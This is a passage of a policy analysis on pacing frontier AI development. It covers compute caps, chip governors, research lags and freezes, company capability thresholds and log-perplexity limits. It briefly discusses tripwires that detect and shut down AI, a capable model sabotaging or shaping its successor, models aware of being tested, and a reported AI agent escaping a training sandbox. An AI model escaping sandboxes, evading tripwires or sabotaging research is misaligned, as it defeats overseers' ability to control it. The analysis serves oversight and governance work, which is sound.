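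Gan (2026), an economist, questions how much safety a cut in capability research adds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra safety compute only from customers, mostly early on, lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. But the regulator in the model must meet a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out long delays. The model therefore compares sources of compute for safety work during a short slowdown, and cannot show what a lasting limit would achieve.

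### Governors built into chips

Audits discover a breach after it has happened, whereas a limiter inside the chip could prevent one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, mentions chips that count their own operations and enforce a limit. A developer might receive a budget of 10²¹ operations a month, roughly what one H100 performs in ordinary use, and get a new budget after an audit.

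A counter in each chip is not enough to cap the size of a model. If a developer spreads a training run of 10²⁴ operations over 10,000 chips, each chip performs 10²⁰, or about three days' work. Each counter would show the same total if the chips had run 10,000 unrelated small jobs. The governor therefore also has to restrict how chips connect to one another, or produce signed records that an inspector can add up.

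Petrie and co-authors, whom Barnett cites, developed the most ambitious design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor next to the AI chip checks each job against a set of rules, and a protective casing disables the chip if somebody tries to open it. "Flexible" means that the parties to an agreement can update the rules without replacing the hardware. They could tighten a cap as algorithms improved, but they could also loosen it, so the limit would be only as stable as the agreement about who may change the rules.

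These governors are still largely designs. Aguirre compares them to the security features in modern phones, so some of the technology already exists. But Scher and colleagues say the coalition would have to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for chips, and they rely at first on inspectors with continuous physical access. The American think tank IFP recommends that government and industry build testbeds for such hardware, prototype the verification technology and construct a fully verifiable data centre. Governors would not restrict chips already sold without them. Under the draft agreement, intelligence agencies and police would have to find those chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.

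### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Suppose that all of this works and nobody ever trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The cap could still fail as a ceiling, because a given number of operations produces more capability every year. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every d months, then after t months a run at the cap is worth

10²⁴ × 2^(t/d)

operations at the efficiency of the day the cap began. With a doubling every eight months, two years bring three doublings, and the same cap buys 8 times as much. If automated research halves the doubling time to four months, two years bring six doublings, and the cap buys 64 times as much. A run at the limit would then be worth 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times what DeepSeek-R1 took, even though the cap started out at a quarter of that model's compute.

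Regulators could try to lower the cap at the same rate. In the faster case, it would have to fall to 1.6 × 10²² operations within two years. In the slower case, it would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁹ after ten years, or 15 doublings. A single H100 can perform that many operations in less than a day, so inspections of data centres would not catch a run that small. This assumes that the doublings continue steadily for a decade, but a permanent ceiling would have to last much longer than that.

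A fixed cap on compute still slows capability growth considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold annually. With compute frozen, only the tripling remains, and a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 6.3 years instead of 2.6.

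Estimates of the real rate differ widely. The doubling time of eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year, comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and co-authors. Barnett rounds this to 3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 by comparing models within the Llama and Qwen families. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures as low as 1.5 for small models and as high as 10.

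| Gain in efficiency per year | Doubling time | What a fixed cap buys after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 2.3 times as much |
| 2.8 times | 8 months | 8 times |
| 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 12 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 100 times |

Most of these estimates predate the acceleration of 2026. METR found that the pace of capability gains at Anthropic nearly doubled, and it does not attribute the change to faster growth in compute. If capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then efficiency growth has sped up by at least the same factor. An efficiency doubling time of eight months would fall to about four, making the 64-fold case realistic for one leading company, though METR's estimate is uncertain.

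OpenAI's figures point the same way but are harder to interpret. They give the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which is each model's average error in predicting held-out text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. More compute also reduces this error, so the faster decline cannot all count as a gain in efficiency.

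In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a store of unused compute within a few months. gw doesn't insist on this explanation, but thinks alternatives should have to improve on it. If it is right, the steep rise in capability will not last. It would also be an example of what Lifland calls a software overhang, in which a limit delays training runs but not research, so unused improvements accumulate. Capability can then jump as soon as somebody lifts or breaks the limit, and rivals may steal the improvements before that happens.

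### Gains that appear only at large scale

A compute cap may lose its effect more slowly than published rates of algorithmic progress suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two measures of this progress: the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, and the rise in capability from a given amount of compute. Most published rates use the first, but a regulator with a fixed cap needs the second. The two can diverge if new methods help large training runs more than small ones.

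*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments and attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over the longer term, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from developers building models large enough to benefit from existing ideas. Progress from that source would stop if compute were held under a fixed cap.

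*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new architecture might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Davidson accepts that this counts against an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, but only slightly. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time, so their figures mostly reflect real improvements at one scale.

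Both arguments can be right, but how much each matters depends on the level of the cap. A cap near today's largest runs would let developers keep nearly all the gains they are now making, and it would erode at roughly the measured rate. A cap far below the frontier, such as MIRI's, would also keep runs too small for some existing methods to be useful. At a rate of 1.5 times a year, such a cap would take more than ten years to erode 64-fold.

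### Whether a cap also slows better algorithms

Researchers have to run experiments to find and test efficiency improvements, so limiting their chips should also slow the erosion. This is the main argument for capping research compute as well as training runs. The worked example leaves out this effect because it assumes that efficiency improves at a rate independent of compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* builds this dependence into a model and concludes that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can do also grows half as fast. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the recent doubling time for software tasks at about seven months, which would become about 14 if compute growth halved. But the model's assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so it cannot show whether automated researchers would make up for slower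 growth in compute.

The benefit of a 15% cap depends on how a 4.3-fold cut in compute would affect research. Suppose efficiency would otherwise double every eight months.

- If the speed of research is proportional to compute, the doubling time becomes 34 months, and a fixed training cap buys 1.6 times as much after two years.
- If it follows the square root of compute, the doubling time becomes 16.5 months, and the cap buys 2.7 times as much.
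- If the speed of research hardly depends on compute, the cap still buys about 8 times as much.

Automation should push the answer towards the first case. Human researchers can keep working when their company has fewer chips, but AI researchers run on chips, and the 15% has to cover those too. A cut would therefore reduce both the experiments and the workforce. But these figures assume that research compute stays at its reduced level, and a percentage cap lets it grow back.

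Barnett's evidence is less encouraging. Barnett used the original papers to estimate how much compute was needed to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with only eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the improvements needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some required many chips to test.

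The count covers published experiments and leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, later tests at large scale, post-training, and everything that companies keep secret. It also weights every improvement equally, but the half that a cap would have blocked might have contributed much more than half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would presumably use them more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

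The compute needed for algorithmic improvements is also rising. Among improvements that needed significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical one will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, and thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

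The MIRI agreement, which Barnett helped to write, bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It cites existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. Its limit on unmonitored chips would not enforce the ban, because anyone could keep 16 H100s, and half of the improvements Barnett studied required no more than eight.

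## Limits on using new models for AI research

A compute cap limits how much research a company can do. A regulator could instead restrict which models may do the research. For example, it could bar a company from using a newly finished model to develop the next one, while still letting the company test the model, sell it or use it for other work.

elifland and romeo (the forum names of Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project) describe two ways to do this. Under a lag of X months, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old, or with newer ones that are no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it may not do AI research with any model above a set level of capability.

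Suppose a company's new models score 50 in January, 60 in May and 70 in September. In October, a six-month lag would limit its researchers to models that score 50 or less. In November, they could start using the May model. A freeze at 55 would never let them use the May model for research.

### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The company can use the model immediately for safety and security work, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. He also proposes a federal law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could increase substantially. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

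Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a matter of degree. At one extreme, Anthropic has for years used models to make its chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI", thinks it may soon be possible, and considers it dangerous for any company to do. He proposes the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between these extremes.

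But the wait depends on a model's age, not on how much of the research it does. After 90 days, a model could build its successor with no human involved, and the successor could do the same after its own 90 days. The waiting period would slow full RSI but not prevent it. Other parts of Amodei's proposed law would have to prevent it, such as the government's power to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

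The announcement came as companies were reporting that AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

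*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics want a much greater slowdown. Häggström now thinks the comparison to a car in fog should have had the car slow from 90 km/h to 85, not to 50. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, waiting 14 days for each would delay this by only 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the recommended wait of 60 to 90 days unless competitors do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between the 14-day wait and the recommended one as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

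Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls waiting periods promising and values the 14-day wait partly as practice. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

### How many generations a lag allows

If each model has to help build the next, a lag of L days limits development to at most 365/L generations a year, however fast training becomes. That is 26 generations with a 14-day lag and 4 with a 90-day lag.

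A full cycle is the lag plus the time it takes to build the model. The table shows how many generations fit into a year.

| Lag | 120 days to build a model | 30 days | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 | 365 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 | 24.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 months | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The same lag has a larger effect on a faster cycle. A 90-day lag cuts the number of generations by 43% if a model takes 120 days to build, and by 75% if it takes 30. The AI Futures Project, which in August suggested a nine-month lag, considers this an advantage because faster progress is riskier. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly might also accept a lag, because they would expect it to have little effect.

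A lag restricts how many generations can be built in a year, but not how much better each one is than the last. It therefore doesn't set a ceiling on capability or limit the gain in capability per year. A company that could build a model in a day could keep to a 90-day lag and still match the earlier example, in which capability rose from 2 to more than 3 million within a year. But if each model has to help build the next, a lag guarantees a minimum time between generations, which Ord's argument against infinite growth relies on.

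The calculation overstates the delay if older models and human researchers can make progress while the new model waits. If the new model would do research k times as fast as they can, a lag of L days costs

L × (1 − 1/k)

days of the new model's research time. With a 14-day lag, this is 7 days if the new model is twice as fast and 12.6 days if it is ten times as fast. The older model might even finish the next one before the wait is over. Generations could then follow each other faster than once every L days, because the newest model would no longer be needed to build its successor.

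Lifland gives estimates for two milestones from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day lag | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day lag | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

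These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer lag assumes the lag starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, the total delay is at most about twice the lag, while Häggström's calculation adds a full lag for each of six generations.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. The company is still doing research during the delay, so it can start the training run with better methods. A shorter delay can therefore achieve more if it restricts the research itself and applies to every new model.

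### Whether a freeze is a ceiling

A freeze sets a permanent limit on the AI that does the research, which makes it look more like a ceiling, but it doesn't limit the models that the research produces. Under a freeze at 55, a company could build and sell a model that scores 90, as long as no model scoring above 55 had worked on it.

The earlier model of research returns, with r = 1 and a first doubling of 30 days, gives an idea of how far such work might go. If a freeze kept the amount of research per day constant, each doubling would take twice as long as the last (30 days, then 60, then 120). Seven doublings, which would improve software 128-fold, would take a little over ten years with the freeze and 210 days without it.

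A freeze would limit the ability of each AI researcher but not the number of them, so the amount of research could still grow. The company could buy more chips, and better software could let it run more copies of a permitted model on the chips it has. How much the freeze slows research depends on whether many copies can replace a better researcher. They probably can't do so fully, since a thousand researchers with mediocre judgment may all miss what one excellent researcher would see. A freeze should therefore slow progress, but it would be a ceiling only if people and permitted models could never build a model above the chosen level.

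Choosing that level is also hard. The AI Futures Project thinks one country could maintain a fixed level only if it were fairly high, because a low one would put the country's companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. But a high level might allow models that can already do most AI research. The group suggests the permitted level could rise over time. The freeze would work as a speed limit if the level rose on a schedule, or as a gate if it rose only after developers met a safety condition.

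A company under a freeze might also have a much better model ready to use the day the freeze ended. Under a lag, each model becomes available after a known time, so less unused capability builds up. A lag is also easier to check, because a regulator can establish a model's age without measuring its ability.

### Which models a lag covers and when the wait begins

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a waiting period in more detail. A developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at different stages of training. It sends an independent auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies those exact weights. Staff may then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable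 models, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among large groups of agents.

Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose "significantly" means five points, and a company trains models that score 50, 54 and 58, each only four points better than the last. annawang closes this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. If that was the 50-point model, the 58-point model has to wait because it is eight points better.

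The starting date of a waiting period also matters. If a 90-day wait begins with an early checkpoint and training continues for another 60 days, only 30 days remain once the model is finished. annawang prevents this by starting a new wait for each checkpoint. Anthropic's 14-day period begins after training.

Under annawang's plan, the developer may continue training a model's weights during the wait. Blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and accumulate better methods to use later. But this exception also allows self-training, in which a model sets itself tasks and learns from a verifier's results. Such a model could keep improving without ever working on a successor. Staff would have to wait before using each new version, but the lag would not limit how capable those versions became.

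### What counts as AI research

Ordinary coding is difficult to classify because the same program can serve several purposes. A new model might fix a fault in a company's data storage and so help both the payroll system and the next training run. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the research is "aimed at" improving capabilities, so someone has to judge its purpose. Larsen and Dean's proposed compute cap depends on the work's effect instead. annawang's plan bans all internal use except safety testing. This ban is simpler to enforce but also blocks harmless work.

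Safety research raises the same problem, because much of it also makes models more useful. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Alternatively, the rule could let a company use new models for safety research, but only on the share of its compute whose results it must publish. An emergency exemption is also useful. In annawang's plan, an auditor can release a particular checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage.

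Customers can also use new models for AI research. elifland and romeo distinguish a lag that applies only inside the company from a "uniform" lag that also covers outside use. An internal lag lets the public use a new model before the company's own researchers do, which gives society time to react. But a startup that the law doesn't cover could use the model to invent a better training method and sell it to the company. A uniform lag would prevent this, but it would also delay ordinary customers' access and the company's income. The AI Futures Project's proposal for compute limits would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy data that outside AI systems generated. The same rules would help enforce an internal lag, but they wouldn't stop useful ideas from spreading.

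No rule can make researchers forget what they have already learned from a model. If a model suggests a better training method shortly before a freeze begins, people can develop the idea themselves or give it to an older model. A company that expected a freeze could also have its best model generate a large store of training data in advance. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt, but a penalty wouldn't undo the research the model had done.

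### Comparison with compute caps

Tentatively, elifland and romeo slightly prefer compute caps to lags and freezes. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, to get both the cap's immediate effect and the longer-term benefits of the lag or freeze. They think the difference between the options is small enough that if one is clearly more feasible, governments should choose it.

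Under a compute cap, the newest model may still do all the permitted research on its successor. If that model had goals of its own, it could sabotage the work or train the successor to share those goals. One benefit of a lag is that it delays a capable model's opportunity to do this and gives people time to examine the model first.

A lag slows research less while models are still weak, because weak models contribute little to it. The AI Futures Project therefore expects progress under a lag to be faster than under its compute limits at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels, where it thinks extra time is most valuable. Over the whole period, however, it estimates that the 15% cap proposed by Larsen and Dean gains about a year, while a 60- to 90-day lag gains two to five months. This compares a severe cap with a fairly short lag, so it does not show that caps are better in general.

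Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another argument for restricting compute. Faster researchers also give a company a reason to buy more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that allowing for this brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to below half. One formula he uses makes research speed proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

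If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, research becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, research becomes twice as fast. A lag in using new models for research directly affects only the labour in this calculation. But if companies buy the extra chips because AI has made their researchers more productive, a lag would also give them less reason to buy those chips.

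A lag does not avoid the difficulty of monitoring compute, since Lifland's point about hidden chips applies to it as well.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use of new models to moving compute away from research. According to elifland and romeo, he mostly discusses this as part of a system based on risk assessments. Such a block ends once assessors accept that the model is safe enough, so it can last longer than a fixed wait if testers find a serious problem, and it needn't delay a model that poses little risk.

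In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, assessors might approve models on weak arguments. A fixed lag avoids this problem because it applies whatever the assessors conclude. Westover's other objection also applies to a fixed lag. A company that keeps a model out of use can still discover better algorithms, and others may steal them.

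## Limits set by measured capability

Developers could test a new model and use the result to decide what happens next, instead of imposing a waiting period regardless of what the model can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described limits of this kind, called tripwires, in *Superintelligence* (2014). A tripwire runs diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without the system detecting them, and shuts it down if they reveal signs of danger.

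Some tripwires react to behaviour. For example, developers could give a sealed-off computer a network port that leads nowhere and shut the AI down if it tries to connect. Others react to ability, and shut the AI down if it becomes too capable before its developers have made it safe. Bostrom thought tripwires were most useful during development, because a mature superintelligence could probably find ways around them.

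Whether a capability tripwire works as a ceiling depends on what people do after a model crosses it. Suppose the limit is 60 points on a test and a model scores 63. The tripwire has enforced a ceiling if the developer deletes the model and never trains another like it. If the developer adds safeguards and continues, the tripwire has only set a condition for going further. The developer might also adjust and retest the model until some version scores 59, which may lower the score more than it lowers the model's ability.

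### The companies' thresholds for AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links extra precautions to what their models can do. All three frameworks set thresholds for the ability to do AI research. The table gives the thresholds from the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

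| Threshold | What the AI can do | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Better protection of the weights against theft, and a written case about the risk that the model pursues goals of its own |
| Anthropic, higher | Speed up progress dramatically, for example by fitting two average years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Still better protection of the weights |
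| OpenAI, "High" | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Security controls of a set standard |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
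| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its earlier rate | Better security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Still better security, and the same review |

Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold stops development by default. OpenAI can end the halt itself by specifying safeguards that meet its own standard. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

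In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on.

Some of these thresholds are based on how fast AI is progressing, and where they are set matters a great deal. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That is close to the twofold threshold in the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks but far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. The comparison is rough because each framework uses a different base period and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

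A company can also confirm a speed-up only after it has happened. Suppose progress runs at five times its 2024 rate and the company needs three months of data to confirm this. By then its models have advanced as far as they would have in 15 months at the 2024 rate. In its framework, OpenAI tries to avoid this delay by also counting a superhuman research scientist as an early sign, but staff then have to judge whether a model meets that description.

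### What happened when models reached a threshold

Anthropic found its lower threshold hard to apply because no standard test shows whether a model can replace a junior researcher. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. None thought better tools could make the model a full replacement within three months. Ordinary tests have become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's own evaluations that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

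Reasonable evaluators can therefore disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

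In the autumn, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its work. It continued developing models but postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and introduced its 14-day waiting period. According to Landymore, Amodei described the postponement as proactive and said that no specific security incident had prompted it. Apparently the company chose to wait and was not required to by the threshold.

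In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep agents away from other systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI paused in response to an incident rather than a capability score, so the pause resembles Bostrom's tripwires on behaviour. It also set no capability limit for later models. By late November, OpenAI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra and for a stronger internal model.

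These events show that companies will sometimes slow down for safety, even at some disadvantage to themselves. But a capability threshold did not stop development in either case. Anthropic's threshold led to more scrutiny and, at most, contributed to a short delay. OpenAI's pause was a stronger response, but the company decided when to begin and end it.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has reached its threshold. Anthropic said it had redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A shared limit would be easier to enforce if it were based on a number that different people could reproduce.

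### Log-perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by log-perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

To calculate it, an evaluator takes text that the model has not seen and divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all the tokens. With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N,

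log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0, so a lower score is better. A limit on log-perplexity is therefore a minimum score, and a model breaks the limit by scoring below it.

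overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from OpenAI's test. The last column below converts each score L into a typical probability for the correct next token, e^(−L).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
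| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The test averages over every token, and many are easy to guess. A model that understands a program better may gain only on the few tokens where that understanding matters, so the differences can look small even when what the models can do changes greatly.

Pachocki's case for the measure starts from the claim that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. Compression and prediction are equivalent because text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of a quarter takes two. GPT-3.5 would need about 1.43 million bits to store a million tokens of OpenAI's test text, while a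 model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 would need about 1.01 million.

If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, a limit on log-perplexity could catch them without anyone naming them in advance. The measure also works the same way whether people or AI agents developed the model, so a regulator of a self-improving system would not have to work out how much of the research the system had done itself.

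Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal's explanation of the urgency. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as log-perplexity approaches 0.70, and expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them.

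The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be. The range includes the score at which the typical probability is exactly one half, but nothing suggests that this score is special. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator who wanted to stop just short of a particular dangerous ability would not yet know which score to choose.

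### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's post of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in their call for limits on superintelligence relative to people. They suggested tracking progress with log-perplexity and, Constantin reports, called it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

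The post leaves the first level open, and it does not say who would check that developers keep to the limits or what would happen to one that did not. As it stands, it would require nothing of developers until someone fills in the numbers. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concluded in a commentary on OpenAI's post that it amounted to having no limits. That is a fair description of the post's current requirements, but it is too harsh on the idea, because a gate with a strict condition could hold for a long time.

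The proposal would let the limits rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human abilities grow. Tying the limits to human abilities could undermine them. Suppose AI may score up to 50 points higher than people, and people score 100. The limit is then 150. If people score 130 when working with that AI, and the regulator counts this as growth in human ability, the limit rises to 180. A better AI could help people score higher still, and the limit would rise again. To prevent this, the regulator would have to measure people without their AI tools.

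Log-perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people, because models already outperform people on it. In 2022, Shlegeris and co-authors found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at predicting the next token. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need a second measure of what people are good at.

### How far a model can overshoot

Developers who test a model only now and then may discover that it has already passed the limit. The largest possible overshoot is

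overshoot = rate of improvement × time between tests

At the yearly rates that Cotra and Denain of METR found for OpenAI's models before and after February 2026, a test every three months would let a model pass a limit by

- 0.022 × 0.25 = 0.0055 at the old rate
- 0.156 × 0.25 = 0.039 at the new rate.

At the new rate, the overshoot is almost twice the width of Pachocki's range. A model could score just above 0.70 on one test and 0.661 on the next, passing through the whole range without anyone noticing. Crossing the range would have taken about 11 months at the old rate but takes 47 days at the new one. To bring the possible overshoot back to 0.0055, developers would have to test every 13 days.

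A regulator could also allow for the overshoot by setting the tripwire early. With quarterly tests and a true limit of 0.70, development would have to stop at 0.739. That margin would be too small if progress sped up again between tests, as it could if each model helps build a better one.

The new rate is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times the old rate, depending on how one fits the trend. The old rate was 0.022 a year, so quarterly tests would allow an overshoot of 0.022 to 0.055. The trend also comes from 13 models at one company. Anthropic's own figures, published on 4 December, show a less obvious acceleration. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's scores had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept improving.

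gw, who attributes the jump to a backlog of research and unused chips at OpenAI, offers some evidence about timing. Brockman described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and gw points out that this is close to the bend in METR's graph. If so, 0.156 a year is a poor forecast of the normal rate. A regulator should still prepare for such jumps, since an unusually large one is exactly what could carry a model past a limit.

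A developer trains a base model for several months at a time, so base models don't improve smoothly through the year. Log-perplexity falls during the training run, and the developer can measure it as often as it likes and stop before the model passes the limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that developers can use loss, another name for the same measure, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This is an advantage over the companies' existing thresholds, which need long evaluations of a finished model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in response to Pachocki's.

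### Why equal models can have different scores

Developers divide text into tokens differently, so comparing their models by error per token is unfair. If two models give the same probability to a text of 1,200 bytes, roughly 1,200 characters of English, each might have a total error of 240. If the first model divides the text into 300 tokens and the second into 400, their errors per token are 0.8 and 0.6.

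| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 240 | 240 |
| Tokens | 300 | 400 |
| Error per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Error per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

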